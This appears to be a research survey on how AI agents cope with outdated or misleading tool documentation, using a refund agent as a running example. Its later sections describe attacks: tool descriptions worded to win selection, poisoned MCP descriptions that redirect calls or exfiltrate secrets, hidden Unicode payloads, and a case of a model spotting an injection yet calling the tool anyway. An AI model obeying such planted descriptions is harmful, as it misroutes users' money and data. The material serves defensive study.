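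The results by type of failure are more relevant to documentation errors. In tasks with the message about an unknown field, the success rate rose from 14.9% to 27.5% with BTM and to 40.0% with both. In tasks where a result contained slightly wrong values, it fell from 33.8% to 29.2% with BTM but rose to 39.8% with both. Advice on what to do after an error can't help an agent that receives no error. Training appears to help a little in these tasks, but even the full system fails most of them.

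Bench2Robust is also weak on the third situation. Its reward gives no credit for stopping at the right moment, because the underlying benchmark counts an impossible task as failed whatever the agent does, so the researchers don't claim that the model has learned when to stop. A shop would want to test this separately, since an agent that can't find the refund tool's new argument should hand the customer to a person.

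### When to retry and when to doubt the page

ToolEVO and Bench2Robust train agents to react in opposite ways to a rejected argument. In Bench2Robust, a message about an unknown field is a temporary fault, so the agent should repeat the documented call, whereas in ToolEVO the documented call will never work again. The tests in *AgentRobustBench* where the first call fails seem to reward the Bench2Robust response. One of their error messages reports that a parameter is no longer valid, yet the original call gets the credit, and an agent that sensibly changes the parameter gets none.

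| Training method | Is the documentation wrong? | Does repeating the documented call help? |
|---|---|---|
| ToolEVO | Yes, for 11 of 12 tools | No |
| ToolRL-DR | Partly: misleading names, descriptions and duplicates | Not applicable, as no calls fail in training |
| NoisyAgent | No | Often |
| PALADIN | No | Depends on the failure |
| Bench2Robust | No | Yes, unless the tool is blocked |

How long an agent should trust the page can be worked out from two quantities. Let $d$ be the probability that the page is outdated, and $t$ the probability that a valid call fails for some passing reason. If an outdated call always fails and passing failures are independent of one another, then after $n$ failures of the same call

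$$P(\text{outdated}) = \frac{d}{d + (1-d)\,t^n}$$

If 5% of pages are outdated and 10% of valid calls fail, the probability that a page is outdated is 34% after one failure, 84% after two, and 98% after three. A single retry is therefore very informative, although less so during an outage, when failures are not independent.

The type of error also matters. Timeouts are a common temporary fault, but a working server rarely reports an unknown field in a valid call, so $t$ for that error might be 0.1%, and one failure is enough to reach 98%. Training that returns unknown-field errors at random removes this difference and teaches the agent to discount its best evidence that an argument has been renamed.

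In ToolEVO's training $d$ is 1 for nearly every tool, and in Bench2Robust's it is 0, so a model trained on either gets no practice in telling the two cases apart. A training set for the refund agent should contain both cases, with the errors a real server would produce, such as a field error when a field has been renamed and a timeout when the server is overloaded. The share of wrong pages should match what the agent will meet in use, as in fine-tuning on false documents.

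Retrying is safe only if the first call had no effect. Bench2Robust guarantees this for every failure that returns an error message, and describes the guarantee as a simplification. A real payment server can send a refund and then time out before it replies, so a retry would refund the customer twice. For calls that move money, training tasks should include such timeouts and grade the agent on the final balance, so that it learns to look up the payment before retrying.

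## Checking calls and repairing documentation at run time

A deployer who can't retrain the model can still fetch current documentation for it, check its calls, and then correct the documentation. The fetching has to happen before the checking, because a program that checks calls against an outdated schema will accept outdated calls. Correcting the documentation is the last step because it requires a record of calls that went wrong.

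### Fetching the current tool list

Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that MCP clients may cache a server's tool list until the list's time limit expires, and that the official Python client does so by default. Servers that predate the July 2026 revision send no time limit, and Model Context Protocol's *2549 TTL for list results* recommends treating their lists as immediately stale.

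With a five-minute limit, the refund agent could go on reading `payment_id` for up to five minutes after the shop renamed the argument. A change notice can close this gap:

1. The server declares that it announces changes to its tool list.
2. The client opens a subscription and asks for these notices.
3. The server confirms which kinds of notice it will send.
4. When the list changes, the server sends a notice.
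5. The client treats its copy as stale, even if the time limit hasn't expired, and requests the list again.

According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server must not send notices that the client hasn't asked for. A client that doesn't ask for them therefore won't learn of a change until its cached copy of the tool documentation expires. Some servers set a time limit on the copy and offer no notices, which Model Context Protocol (2026) permits. For a tool that moves money, such as one that issues refunds, the client can bypass its cached copy and fetch the documentation again. The official TypeScript client has an option for this, described in Model Context Protocol's *Cache responses*, which adds one request per refund.

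The notice indicates only that the list has changed, not which tool, and tool definitions have no version numbers, so the client has to compare the old and new definitions itself. A short program can do this by storing a fingerprint of each definition, and can sort the differences by type. A new required argument will make old calls fail, but after a description is reworded, old calls may succeed and do something else, so a person should read the new description before the agent uses the tool again for something like a refund.

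New documentation helps only if it reaches the model. In a thread titled *MCP* on the Cursor code editor's forum, users complain that the editor doesn't act on change notices during a session. An agent that retrieves pages from its own document store likewise keeps getting outdated pages until someone updates the store.

Even an up-to-date list contains only what the server's developers wrote, so refreshing it removes stale copies but not the mismatches between description and code that Shi and colleagues found in about a tenth of tools.

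### Validating and repairing a call

Checking calls on the client's side is useful even though MCP servers must validate the inputs they receive. The server's error may be as vague as "Bad request", and it may never reach the model. If the client checks the call first, the deployer controls the wording of the error, and the client never sends the faulty call.

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, built such a check, called SchemaShield-Lite. They describe a tool's interface as $I = (d, s, C)$, where $d$ is the description, $s$ the schema and $C$ the set of tools that the model can choose from. Drift changes one or more of these while the tool goes on doing the same thing:

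$$\Delta = \delta_c \circ \delta_s \circ \delta_d$$

The operator $\delta_d$ changes the tool's description, for example by adding examples with outdated field names. $\delta_s$ renames or reorders the arguments in the schema, and $\delta_c$ adds distractor tools whose descriptions overlap with the correct tool's.

Suppose the refund tool's schema correctly requires `charge_id`, but an old example in the description still has `payment_id`. The repair then goes as follows:

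1. The model copies the example and writes a call with `payment_id`.
2. The validator checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. It reports that `charge_id` is missing.
3. The model receives the task again, with its faulty call, the list of faults and a compact card that gives the tool's name, description, required fields and types.
4. The model gets one chance to write a corrected call, and wherever possible the software forces it to use the same tool.

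If the initial call doesn't name a tool, the model first gets another chance to choose one from the visible tools, a step called candidate-set retry. This raised final accuracy from 0.780 to 0.813 on one benchmark and from 0.725 to 0.805 on the other, compared with an earlier version that skipped such calls.

The first benchmark, DICE-300, consists of 300 tasks from conversations in which several people mention the necessary details. The second, BFCL-200, has 200 single requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and the researchers changed its documentation more heavily, with three distractors per task instead of one. The main results are for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

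| | DICE-300 | BFCL-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the changes | 0.717 | 0.580 |
| Accuracy with SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.805 |
| Right calls that the changes broke | 22 | 45 |
| Of these, repaired | 19 | 33 |
| Extra tokens | 32.6% | 47.1% |

In a separate run on DICE-300, accuracy before the documentation changes was 0.763. On BFCL-200, the model failed 84 tasks after the changes, 45 of which it had previously solved. It had therefore failed at least 39 tasks before the changes, so its earlier accuracy was at most 0.805. The same calculation gives at most 0.790 for the main run on DICE-300. So on both benchmarks, accuracy with repair was at least as high as before the changes.

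Part of the improvement is unrelated to documentation changes. Of the tasks gained through repair, the model had also failed 10 of 29 on DICE-300 and 12 of 45 on BFCL-200 before the changes. A deployer may welcome these extra gains, but the total gains overstate how much of the damage from drift the method undoes.

To check whether a second attempt would have been enough, the researchers ran two simpler methods in separate runs:

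| | DICE-300 | BFCL-200 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.713 | 0.590 |
| Same prompt again | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Prompt that the call was invalid, with the names of the tools | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.795 |

Plain retry is a weak baseline because the researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it pick the most probable output each time, so the same prompt usually produces the same call. The prompt in the third row is a fairer comparison, and SchemaShield-Lite still beats it by 6 points on DICE-300 and 17 on BFCL-200. That prompt lacks the specific list of faults.

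Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report that repair never turned a right call into a wrong one. Repair had few chances to do so, because it starts only when a call violates the schema, and on these benchmarks such a call is almost always wrong already. The main drawback of repair is the added time. In a rerun on BFCL-200, a repair took 13.0 seconds on average and occurred in 27% of tasks, which adds about 3.5 seconds per task.

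Results for other models on BFCL-200 vary widely. Accuracy for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 0.635 to 0.845. For Llama-4-Scout it rose only from 0.635 to 0.665, because the model often left out the tool's name and in 43 tasks still omitted it on the retry. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy had fallen only from 0.865 to 0.840 before the repair, and its recovery to 0.860 could be chance. Since GPT-4o-mini is well behind current models, the strongest agents probably need this kind of repair least.

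### What did the damage

The researchers then applied each kind of change alone to DICE-300:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.760 | 0.747 | 4 |
| Schema only | 0.767 | 0.760 | 2 |
| One distractor tool only | 0.757 | 0.710 | 14 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 15 |

The distractor accounts for nearly all the damage, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that deployers should watch the growth of their tool catalogue more closely than small edits to descriptions. That is reasonable for these tasks, but each originally had exactly one tool, so the distractor introduced a choice between tools. Adding a tool to a catalogue of twenty may do less harm, or more if the new tool closely resembles an old one.

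Putting the compact cards into the first prompt worked surprisingly well even without validation and repair, with accuracy after the changes of 0.770 on DICE-300 and 0.810 on BFCL-200. The full method reached 0.827 and 0.795 in the same tests, where its repair step had the advantage of being told which tool was right. Rewriting each tool's documentation as a short card with the current field names requires no second call to the model, so it is worth trying before building a repair loop.

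The changes in these tests are synthetic, so the researchers compared them with 11 entries in the changelogs of Notion and the payment company Stripe. Six entries matched the tests' changes to descriptions and schemas, three resembled the added tools, and two were larger restructurings that the method doesn't cover.

### When the schema itself is wrong

The model lost only two tasks after the researchers renamed a field in the schema, but they had shown it the new schema and counted a call as right if it used the new name. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model handles outdated documentation. In ToolQA-D, where the prompt contained the old interface and the server ran a new one, the statically fine-tuned Llama3-8B lost about 50 points on the easy questions.

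SchemaShield-Lite works on the condition that the validator's schema matches the deployed interface, and only the examples, names or neighbouring tools mislead the model. Without that condition, validation enforces the error:

| Validator's schema | Server expects | Model's call | Validator's verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `charge_id` | `charge_id` | `payment_id`, from an old example | Invalid | Repair produces the right call |
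| `payment_id` | `charge_id` | `payment_id` | Valid | The server rejects the call |
| `payment_id` | `charge_id` | `charge_id`, from a changelog | Invalid | Repair produces a wrong call |
| `amount` is a number | Cents | 25 | Valid | The customer gets $0.25 |

The third row is the worst, because the agent had found the right name and the validator made it go back to the old one. The benchmarks contain no such cases, so the count of zero harmful repairs doesn't cover them.

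Stricter schemas can make the unit problem worse. Suppose the shop caps refunds at $500 by giving `amount` a maximum of 500, and then the server switches to cents while the schema stays the same. The validator will reject the correct call for a $25 refund, which contains 2,500, and the model will probably change the amount to 25, which would refund only 25 cents.

These cases suggest that when a call passes the local check but the server reports an unknown field, the client should fetch the tool list again before the model retries. If the new list still has the old field name, the server's documentation is wrong, and the agent should follow the error message and turn off the check for that field. A client can also refetch the list after an "unknown tool" error, without passing the error on to the model.

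Server owners can guard against unit errors more simply by renaming a parameter when they change its unit. If the shop renames `amount` to `amount_cents`, calls written for the old interface fail with an error message instead of paying out the wrong sum.

### Rewriting documentation from use

When the page is wrong at the source, someone has to correct it or add a note that overrides it. Chen and colleagues describe how ToolEVO's agent does this within a single task, by writing a new description into its prompt after a successful call. Other methods keep the correction for later tasks and differ mainly in what they accept as evidence that a page is wrong.

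*EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method that uses almost no such evidence. ChatGPT condenses each tool's documentation into a short description and adds example calls with values filled in. This cut the documentation's average length from 2,530 to 748 tokens on ToolBench, a large collection of public APIs. On two of ToolBench's hardest sets of requests, GPT-4's success rate rose from 46.0% to 70.0%, with GPT-4 also acting as the judge. The method runs its example calls to check them, so an example with the old `payment_id` would fail. But it writes the description from the existing page alone, so a wrong unit on the page carries over into the description.

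*Beyond Static Toolsets* (Wu, Meij and Yilmaz, 2026) presents ContDa (continual documentation adaptation), which uses test calls to update tool documentation. When a toolset changes, ContDa uses what it has learned about related tools to choose test calls for a new one. A reply that doesn't fit the tool's description is a sign that the description is wrong, so ContDa rewrites it to match the replies. It also adds notes on which of several similar tools to prefer and which to keep as a fallback.

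On versions of StableToolBench and RestBench in which the tools change over time, ContDa improved the agent's average performance, and the agent failed few of the tasks it had solved before. The improvement came from discovering what new tools can do, so it is weaker evidence that the method corrects false statements about old ones. Bingo-W's repository *ContDa* includes an optional server that uses a language model to make up a reply when the real tool is unavailable. A made-up reply can't show that the real tool has changed, so the server is unsuitable when ContDa is used to find outdated documentation.

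*DocsChisel* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) repairs documentation using the results of whole tasks instead of single calls. It needs tasks with known correct outcomes. The agent attempts the tasks, and a language model compares each failed attempt with the correct outcome, decides which part of the documentation might be responsible, and adds, removes or rewrites that part. The agent then repeats the tasks with the new page, and DocsChisel keeps the page only if the success rate on a separate validation set is at least as high as with the original.

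On average, DocsChisel raised the task success rate by a relative 95.89% over the original documentation and 46.11% over the best competing method in each setting. The original success rate was low in several kinds of task, so small absolute gains there count as large relative ones. For example, a rise from 10% to 20% is a relative gain of 100%. The absolute results depend heavily on which model rewrites the documentation. A GPT-4o agent succeeded on 56.25% of data analysis tasks with documentation rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.63% with documentation rewritten by GLM-5, and 21.25% with documentation rewritten by GPT-4o itself.

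Lu and colleagues also found that different agents work best with different documentation. Removing the labels that mark arguments as optional lowered GPT-4o's success rate but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 7.5 percentage points. A deployer who tunes documentation for one model should therefore test it again after switching to another.

*Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experience-driven guidance (ExpG), a method that learns from the agent's own log without needing to know the correct outcomes. A language model reads each past call and answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the arguments had the right format. Calls with the same ten answers form a group, and a second model summarises a sample from the groups into guidance on how to use the tool and what tends to go wrong.

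ExpG normally puts this guidance in the prompt. If at least 80% of a tool's recorded calls show the same fault, and there are enough of them, it writes the guidance into the tool's schema, where it binds the agent more strictly. Averaged over three runs, it improved the overall success rate of each model:

| Model | No guidance | Documentation refined by test calls (DRAFT) | ExpG |
|---|---|---|---|
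| GPT-5 nano | 70.62 | 71.58 | 79.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.66 | 77.80 | 82.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.41 | 75.18 | 81.82 |

DRAFT is an earlier method that generates inputs for a tool, runs it and revises the documentation according to the results. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method, PLAY2PROMPT. In these tests, DRAFT's trial calls hardly helped, and they made DeepSeek-V3's results slightly worse. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because trying a tool on its own doesn't reveal the mistakes agents make with it in the middle of a task.

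On one benchmark, three recorded calls per tool were enough to raise the score from 77.29% to 82.26%, and nine gave the best result. Recording these calls is quick for a lookup tool, but for the refund tool, nine recorded calls after a change could mean that nine customers get the wrong refund.

These methods would treat the errors of the refund tool differently:

| Method | Evidence that a page is wrong | Old argument name | Dollars for cents |
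|---|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | An example call fails | Caught when the example runs | Missed, unless someone checks the result |
| ContDa | A test call's reply doesn't fit the page | Caught | Caught only if the reply shows the sum in money |
| DocsChisel | A task ends differently from the known right outcome | Caught | Caught if the outcome includes the sum paid |
| ExpG | A model judges past calls to be faulty | Caught | Caught only if the reply or a later step shows the sum in money |

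No paper tested these two errors, so the entries are inferred from how the methods work. DocsChisel has the strongest evidence, but somebody must keep the correct outcomes it relies on up to date. If the stored outcome is an outdated list of calls with `payment_id`, the method will change a correct page to match it.

Corrections can also become outdated. A note that the refund tool takes cents will lead to wrong refund amounts if the shop later switches the tool back to dollars. ExpG discards old records and those that later results suggest were unhelpful. A deployer can also store each correction with the fingerprint of the definition it corrects, and recheck the correction when the fingerprint changes.

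### Test calls and irreversible actions

A test call is safest when the tool only reads data, the agent already knows the right answer, and the reply can settle the question. For example, before issuing a refund, the agent can look up an old payment that it knows was $25. If the reply gives the amount as 2,500, the service probably counts in cents. This doesn't prove that the refund tool uses the same unit, but the lookup changes no data, and the result is reason enough to stop and ask.

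A tester can also make a call that should fail. MCP servers must validate their inputs, so a refund call without any arguments may return an error that lists the required fields. The tester should be careful about which fields to leave out, because a server might refund the full payment if the call specifies a payment but no amount.

Calling the refund tool on a live account to learn which unit it uses is never harmless. An amount of 1 refunds either a dollar or a cent, and the money is gone in both cases. Sending an email or deleting a file is no easier to undo. For such tools, the deployer needs a test copy of the server and must make sure it runs the same version as the real one.

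The larger problem is that the agent relies on the documentation it is testing to tell whether a call is harmless. A tool described as a file search may delete the file, and MCP's read-only labels are too often missing or untrustworthy to rule this out. So a person should choose which tools an agent may try out.

### Failures without an error message

Validation catches only malformed calls, and many wrong calls are well formed. In the SchemaShield-Lite tests, the researchers emphasise that nearly all the calls broken by drift violated the schema. But among all calls that were wrong after the changes, 22 of 85 on DICE-300 and 11 of 84 on BFCL-200 passed the validator. These calls never trigger the repair step.

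The tool's reply can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a faulty calculator that returns an incorrect number and reports success, and cite a 2024 paper by Sun, Min, Chang and Bisk, *Tools Fail*, on detecting such silent errors. ExpG checks for them with some of its ten questions, which cover whether the tool ran reliably and returned what one would expect. Its results don't report silent errors separately, so they don't show how many the judge finds. The researchers list wrong attributions and overreactions among its failures.

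A judge can only work with what the reply contains. If the refund server replies "refund created, amount 25", the reply matches the request and the judge will record a success. The summary may then list amounts in dollars among the patterns that work, which would add the error to the guidance. If the reply is instead "refunded $0.25", even a simple program could catch the error.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server declare an output schema and recommends that clients check replies against it. This check would reveal a missing or renamed field, but it can't detect the calculator's wrong number or the refund in the wrong unit, because both values are numbers, as the schema requires.

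A better check for the refund tool compares the effect with the request. Suppose the customer paid $50 and should get $25 back. After the refund, the agent looks up the payment and finds an amount of 5,000 and a refunded sum of 25. The refund should be half of the payment, and it is half of one percent. The check works without knowing the unit, because both numbers come from the same record and the unit cancels out:

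$$\frac{\text{refunded}}{\text{paid}} = \frac{25}{5000} = 0.005 \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{\$25}{\$50} = 0.5$$

The deployer can write such a check for each tool that matters. The check needs neither a language model nor correct documentation of the refund tool, but it does need an independent source of information. It proves nothing if the lookup tool only repeats what the agent sent, or if the same faulty code produces both records.

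This check comes after the payment, so it limits the damage to one refund. To prevent that one too, someone has to see the amount before the money is sent. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs and ask them to confirm sensitive operations. But a user who sees "amount: 25" will approve it, because the number looks right.

The July 2026 revision allows a better question, because a server can interrupt a call to ask for further input. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, says it plans to use this to confirm costs and deletions. If the refund server asks "Refund $0.25?", the person can see how the server has interpreted the number and can refuse.

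## Tool descriptions written to mislead

A programmer who forgets to update a page doesn't choose an error that the agent will miss. Someone who writes a false description on purpose can try several versions on the same model and publish the one that works. Let $p_i$ be the share of accidental errors that are of type $i$, and $m_i$ the probability that the agent misses an error of that type. Then

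$$\text{accidents missed} = \sum_i p_i m_i, \qquad \text{deliberate errors missed} = \max_i m_i$$

Some invented numbers for the refund tool show how far apart these can be:

| Error | Share of accidents | Agent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed argument | 70% | 5% |
| Missing required field | 25% | 10% |
| Wrong unit | 5% | 90% |

This agent misses 10.5% of accidental errors, but 90% of the errors introduced by an attacker who always misstates the unit. If more training halves its miss rates for renamed arguments and missing fields, it will miss 7.5% of accidental errors but still miss 90% of the attacker's.

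The attacker also controls the features a model learns to use to tell good pages from bad ones. If the model has learned to trust recent pages, the attacker can put today's date on a false one. When a deployer trains the agent on known attacks, the attacker can write a new description the next day.

An accidental error in a tool description often breaks the user's task, which draws attention to it. A careful attacker avoids this by letting the task succeed. *When the Manual Lies*, a benchmark of such attacks, therefore measures both completed user requests and successful attacks (*When the Manual Lies* (2026)).

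The author of a misleading description may want one of three things:

- *To get the tool chosen.* A rival payment service praises its own refund tool, and the agent sends the shop's refunds through it.
- *To get a tool called wrongly.* A description misstates a unit or a recipient, and the money goes astray in the author's favour.
- *To smuggle in instructions.* The description of a weather tool contains an order about refunds or customer data, which the agent reads along with everything else in its prompt.

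### How wording shifts tool choice

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with a single suitable tool. They gave the model two copies of that tool, one with the original description and one with an edited version. The copies did the same thing, so any preference between them came from the wording or the order.

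Order alone had a large effect. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the other in 13.6%. The researchers therefore ran each request in both orders, which made 516 tests. The scores below are the percentages of tests in which the model called each copy correctly. They can add up to more than 100 because a model may call both:

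| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1: edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the best tool and asks for priority | 78.3 / 10.5 | 66.9 / 8.5 |
| Claims active maintenance | 79.7 / 18.6 | 47.7 / 27.1 |
| Claims over 100,000 users | 57.9 / 45.0 | 38.2 / 37.8 |
| Adds a usage example | 47.3 / 41.9 | 46.7 / 29.3 |
| Combines several edits | 75.6 / 6.2 | 69.6 / 6.2 |

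In a larger comparison of ten models, a tool whose description claimed it was the best was used 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 7.3% for the competing tool. The gap was widest for the reasoning model o4-mini, at 87.2% to 0.0%. The researchers wrote or generated these simple edits only once. *ToolTweak* (2025) revises names and descriptions repeatedly, and reports that this raised a tool's share of use from about 20% to as much as 81%.

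In Faghih's tests, both copies of a tool worked, so choosing the praised copy left the user no worse off. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested whether agents also choose a praised tool when it can't do the job. The main tests used two small recent models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of selections by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification had about the same effect as a single superlative.

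Praise never led either model to a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when the tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, praise raised nano's choice of it from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. In one task the agent had to handle a 300 MB file, and nano picked a praised tool with a 5 MB limit in 80% of trials. (Wang separated numeric limits from the others only after seeing the data, and mini's figure covers just two kinds of task.)

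In an earlier, exploratory test, a warning in the system prompt reduced the preference for sales language in only one of five models. Changing the tool listings worked better. When the listings gave limits as separate fields and left out sales text, nano chose the capable tool in 88% of trials, up from 49%. Most of that gain came from removing the praise, since nano already chose it in 84% of trials when the listings used ordinary prose without praise.

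A registry can make this change without retraining anyone's model, but someone still has to check that the number in the field is true. Faghih and colleagues raise a similar objection to training models to be less sensitive to wording, because nothing guarantees that a description matches what the tool does. They propose giving agents records of how a tool behaved in earlier use, collected by a trusted third party or agreed on by many agents.

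### Poisoned descriptions on MCP servers

Security researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for hiding instructions in a tool's description. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built from 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. Each test case adds one poisoned tool to a server's list. The poisoned tool never runs, but its description leads the agent to misuse a legitimate tool, so limiting what the poisoned tool may do doesn't prevent the attack.

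Averaged over 20 model settings, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was highest against o1-mini, at 72.8%, and no model refused more than 3% of the attacks. The most successful attacks, at 46.7%, changed an argument of a call the user wanted. The researchers attribute this to the call still matching the user's request except for one value. The refund agent is exposed in the same way, because a refund to the wrong recipient looks much like a correct one.

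These models are now old, and the test counted the calls a model wrote but did not run them. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the calls in their tests. In July 2026 they combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups. The set-ups were 11 agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and OpenAI's plain API. The agent had access to an honest server, a hostile one and a folder with a planted secret, and the user asked for something harmless.

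An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call that served it, such as one aimed at the attacker's address, or if a request arrived there. By that measure 22.9% succeeded, with very large differences between models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
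| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret was confirmed to have reached the attacker's address in only 12.1% of the successful attacks. For most of the others, the evidence is that the agent made the call, often because the call went to a tool on the hostile server that returned a dummy reply in the test.

The choice of framework mattered much less. Nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the frameworks checked descriptions for hidden instructions. The researchers sent five reports of such problems to four organisations, which rejected all five. In several replies, the organisations placed responsibility on another part of the system or on the user who installs the server.

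Newer models aren't always safer. Anthropic's recent models resisted these attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than Mistral Large 2. Reasoning doesn't always help either. In MCPTox, 58.5% of the attacks succeeded against Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, compared with 23.7% with it off. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the five conditions that relied on a description's wording, the newer group's average was lower in three and unchanged in two.

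The lowest rates call for some caution. Every model faced the same scenarios, which derive from published techniques, so a provider may have trained its model on similar ones, and nobody adapted the attacks to Claude Fable 5. Recognising an attack also doesn't always prevent the harmful call, since Claude Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection in four of its ten failures and then made the call anyway.

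### Whether training on accidents carries over

No published study seems to have tested this directly by training one model on distractors or outdated pages and another without them, then letting an attacker tailor misleading descriptions to each. The closest is the *AgentRobustBench* experiment, in which training on other alterations helped only a little against misleading descriptions. Those descriptions followed fixed patterns and weren't tailored to the trained model.

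Existing robustness training should help somewhat against descriptions written to mislead. A model trained on distractors has practised ignoring text in its prompt, and an instruction about refunds in a weather tool's description is irrelevant to most requests. A model that has learned to quote the line it relies on may ignore praise in a tool's description, because praise gives it no such line to quote. ToolEVO's training should also help when a misleading description leads to a failed call and an honest server returns an error message.

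Training on distractors or error messages seems less likely to protect a model against a more competent attacker. Distractors are easy to reject because they have nothing to do with the task. RAFT also trains the model to follow relevant pages, so the model may follow a misleading description that an attacker has written to look relevant. Training on error messages doesn't help if the call succeeds or if the attacker also writes the tool's replies.

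Training a defence on an attack does not fully stop it. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering a tool's description alone can change the arguments an agent passes to it, and that the paper's attack still outperformed the alternatives against a defence trained on examples of that attack. A deployer might reasonably hope that distractor training stops crude attacks, but shouldn't rely on it against an attacker who tests descriptions on the same agent.

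### Training models to treat text as data

A more direct approach is to train the model never to obey instructions in untrusted text. The software puts such text in a separate message type. Each training example contains a planted instruction in that message type and a target response that completes the user's task without following the planted instruction.

Meta-SecAlign, a leading model of this kind, kept attack success below 10% on fixed attacks. Under adaptive attacks, which revise the planted text according to how the defended model responds, success exceeded 95%. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, blame weak training attacks and the training loss. Their own loss is

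$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{inj})}{\pi_{undef}(y_w \mid x_{clean})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{inj})}{\pi_{undef}(y_l \mid x_{clean})}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{undef}$ is the undefended model it started from. The response $y_w$ does the user's task, and $y_l$ follows the planted instruction. The input $x_{inj}$ contains that instruction and $x_{clean}$ doesn't. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. Meta-SecAlign's loss is the same except that it has $x_{inj}$ in the denominators too.

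That small difference changes how progress is measured. Suppose the undefended model assigns $y_l$ 100 times the probability of $y_w$ when the planted instruction is present, and $y_w$ 1,000 times the probability of $y_l$ when it is absent. Suppose also that, after some training, the new model assigns them equal probability under attack. The expression in brackets is then $+4.6\beta$ with the old loss, so the example appears largely solved. With the new loss it is $-6.9\beta$, and training continues until the model behaves as if the planted instruction weren't there.

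Chen and colleagues also trained a model on stronger attacks, which another model refined over up to 240 attempts per example. They tested the trained model on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in what agents read while working. With 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against this model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The model's performance on nine benchmarks without attacks didn't noticeably fall.

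This is good evidence for emails and web pages, but the method is poorly suited to tool documentation. It assumes that the software has already labelled which text is untrusted, and it excludes cases where the agent should follow instructions in that text. An agent has to follow many of the instructions in a tool's description, such as writing dates in a certain format. The model may therefore reject correct documentation if the deployer labels descriptions as untrusted, but the training doesn't apply to descriptions left in the trusted part of the prompt.

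Training a model to ignore instructions planted in tool descriptions also does not protect it from false statements. If a description says amounts are in dollars when the tool expects cents, a model asked to refund $25 will refund 25 cents, even if it treats the description purely as data. The training teaches the model to respond as it would have without the planted text, but without the line about units it would have to guess. The training does not stop praise for a tool from influencing the model either. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) points out that a description can shift an agent's choice without overriding any instruction. Shi and colleagues note that MCP has no built-in way to verify that a description is true.

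### Defences outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a practical reason to consider defences other than training. It tested nine defences against an attacker that tried to extract secrets from the prompt and learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which inspected each response before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. This was partly because its developers knew which secrets to look for, which made the task easier.

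**Pinning and signing.** The fingerprints used to detect outdated definitions can also detect hostile changes. In pinning, the client stores a fingerprint of a tool's definition when the deployer approves the tool, and blocks the tool if the definition changes. A digital signature adds proof of who published the definition. Pinning stops an attacker from winning approval with an honest description and replacing it later. It doesn't detect a description that was false from the start, or a server that changes its code without changing the description. If the client keeps using the old text after an honest update, its documentation will be outdated, so the client should suspend the tool until someone has reviewed the change.

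A reviewer can catch an odd instruction only by seeing exactly what the model will receive. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes how an approval screen can fail to display part of a description. Shaikh and Montaruli's automatic scanner, which looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length, rejected only 20 of their 45 scenarios. It also flagged nine of 125 honest descriptions, six of them because they legitimately mentioned another tool.

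Neither a reviewer nor a scanner can tell from its description whether the refund tool actually takes dollars or cents. TRUSTDESC, a system mentioned in *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), generates descriptions from the tool's code instead of using the developer's text. This requires access to the code, which the operator of a remote server may not give, and some assurance that the server runs the same version.

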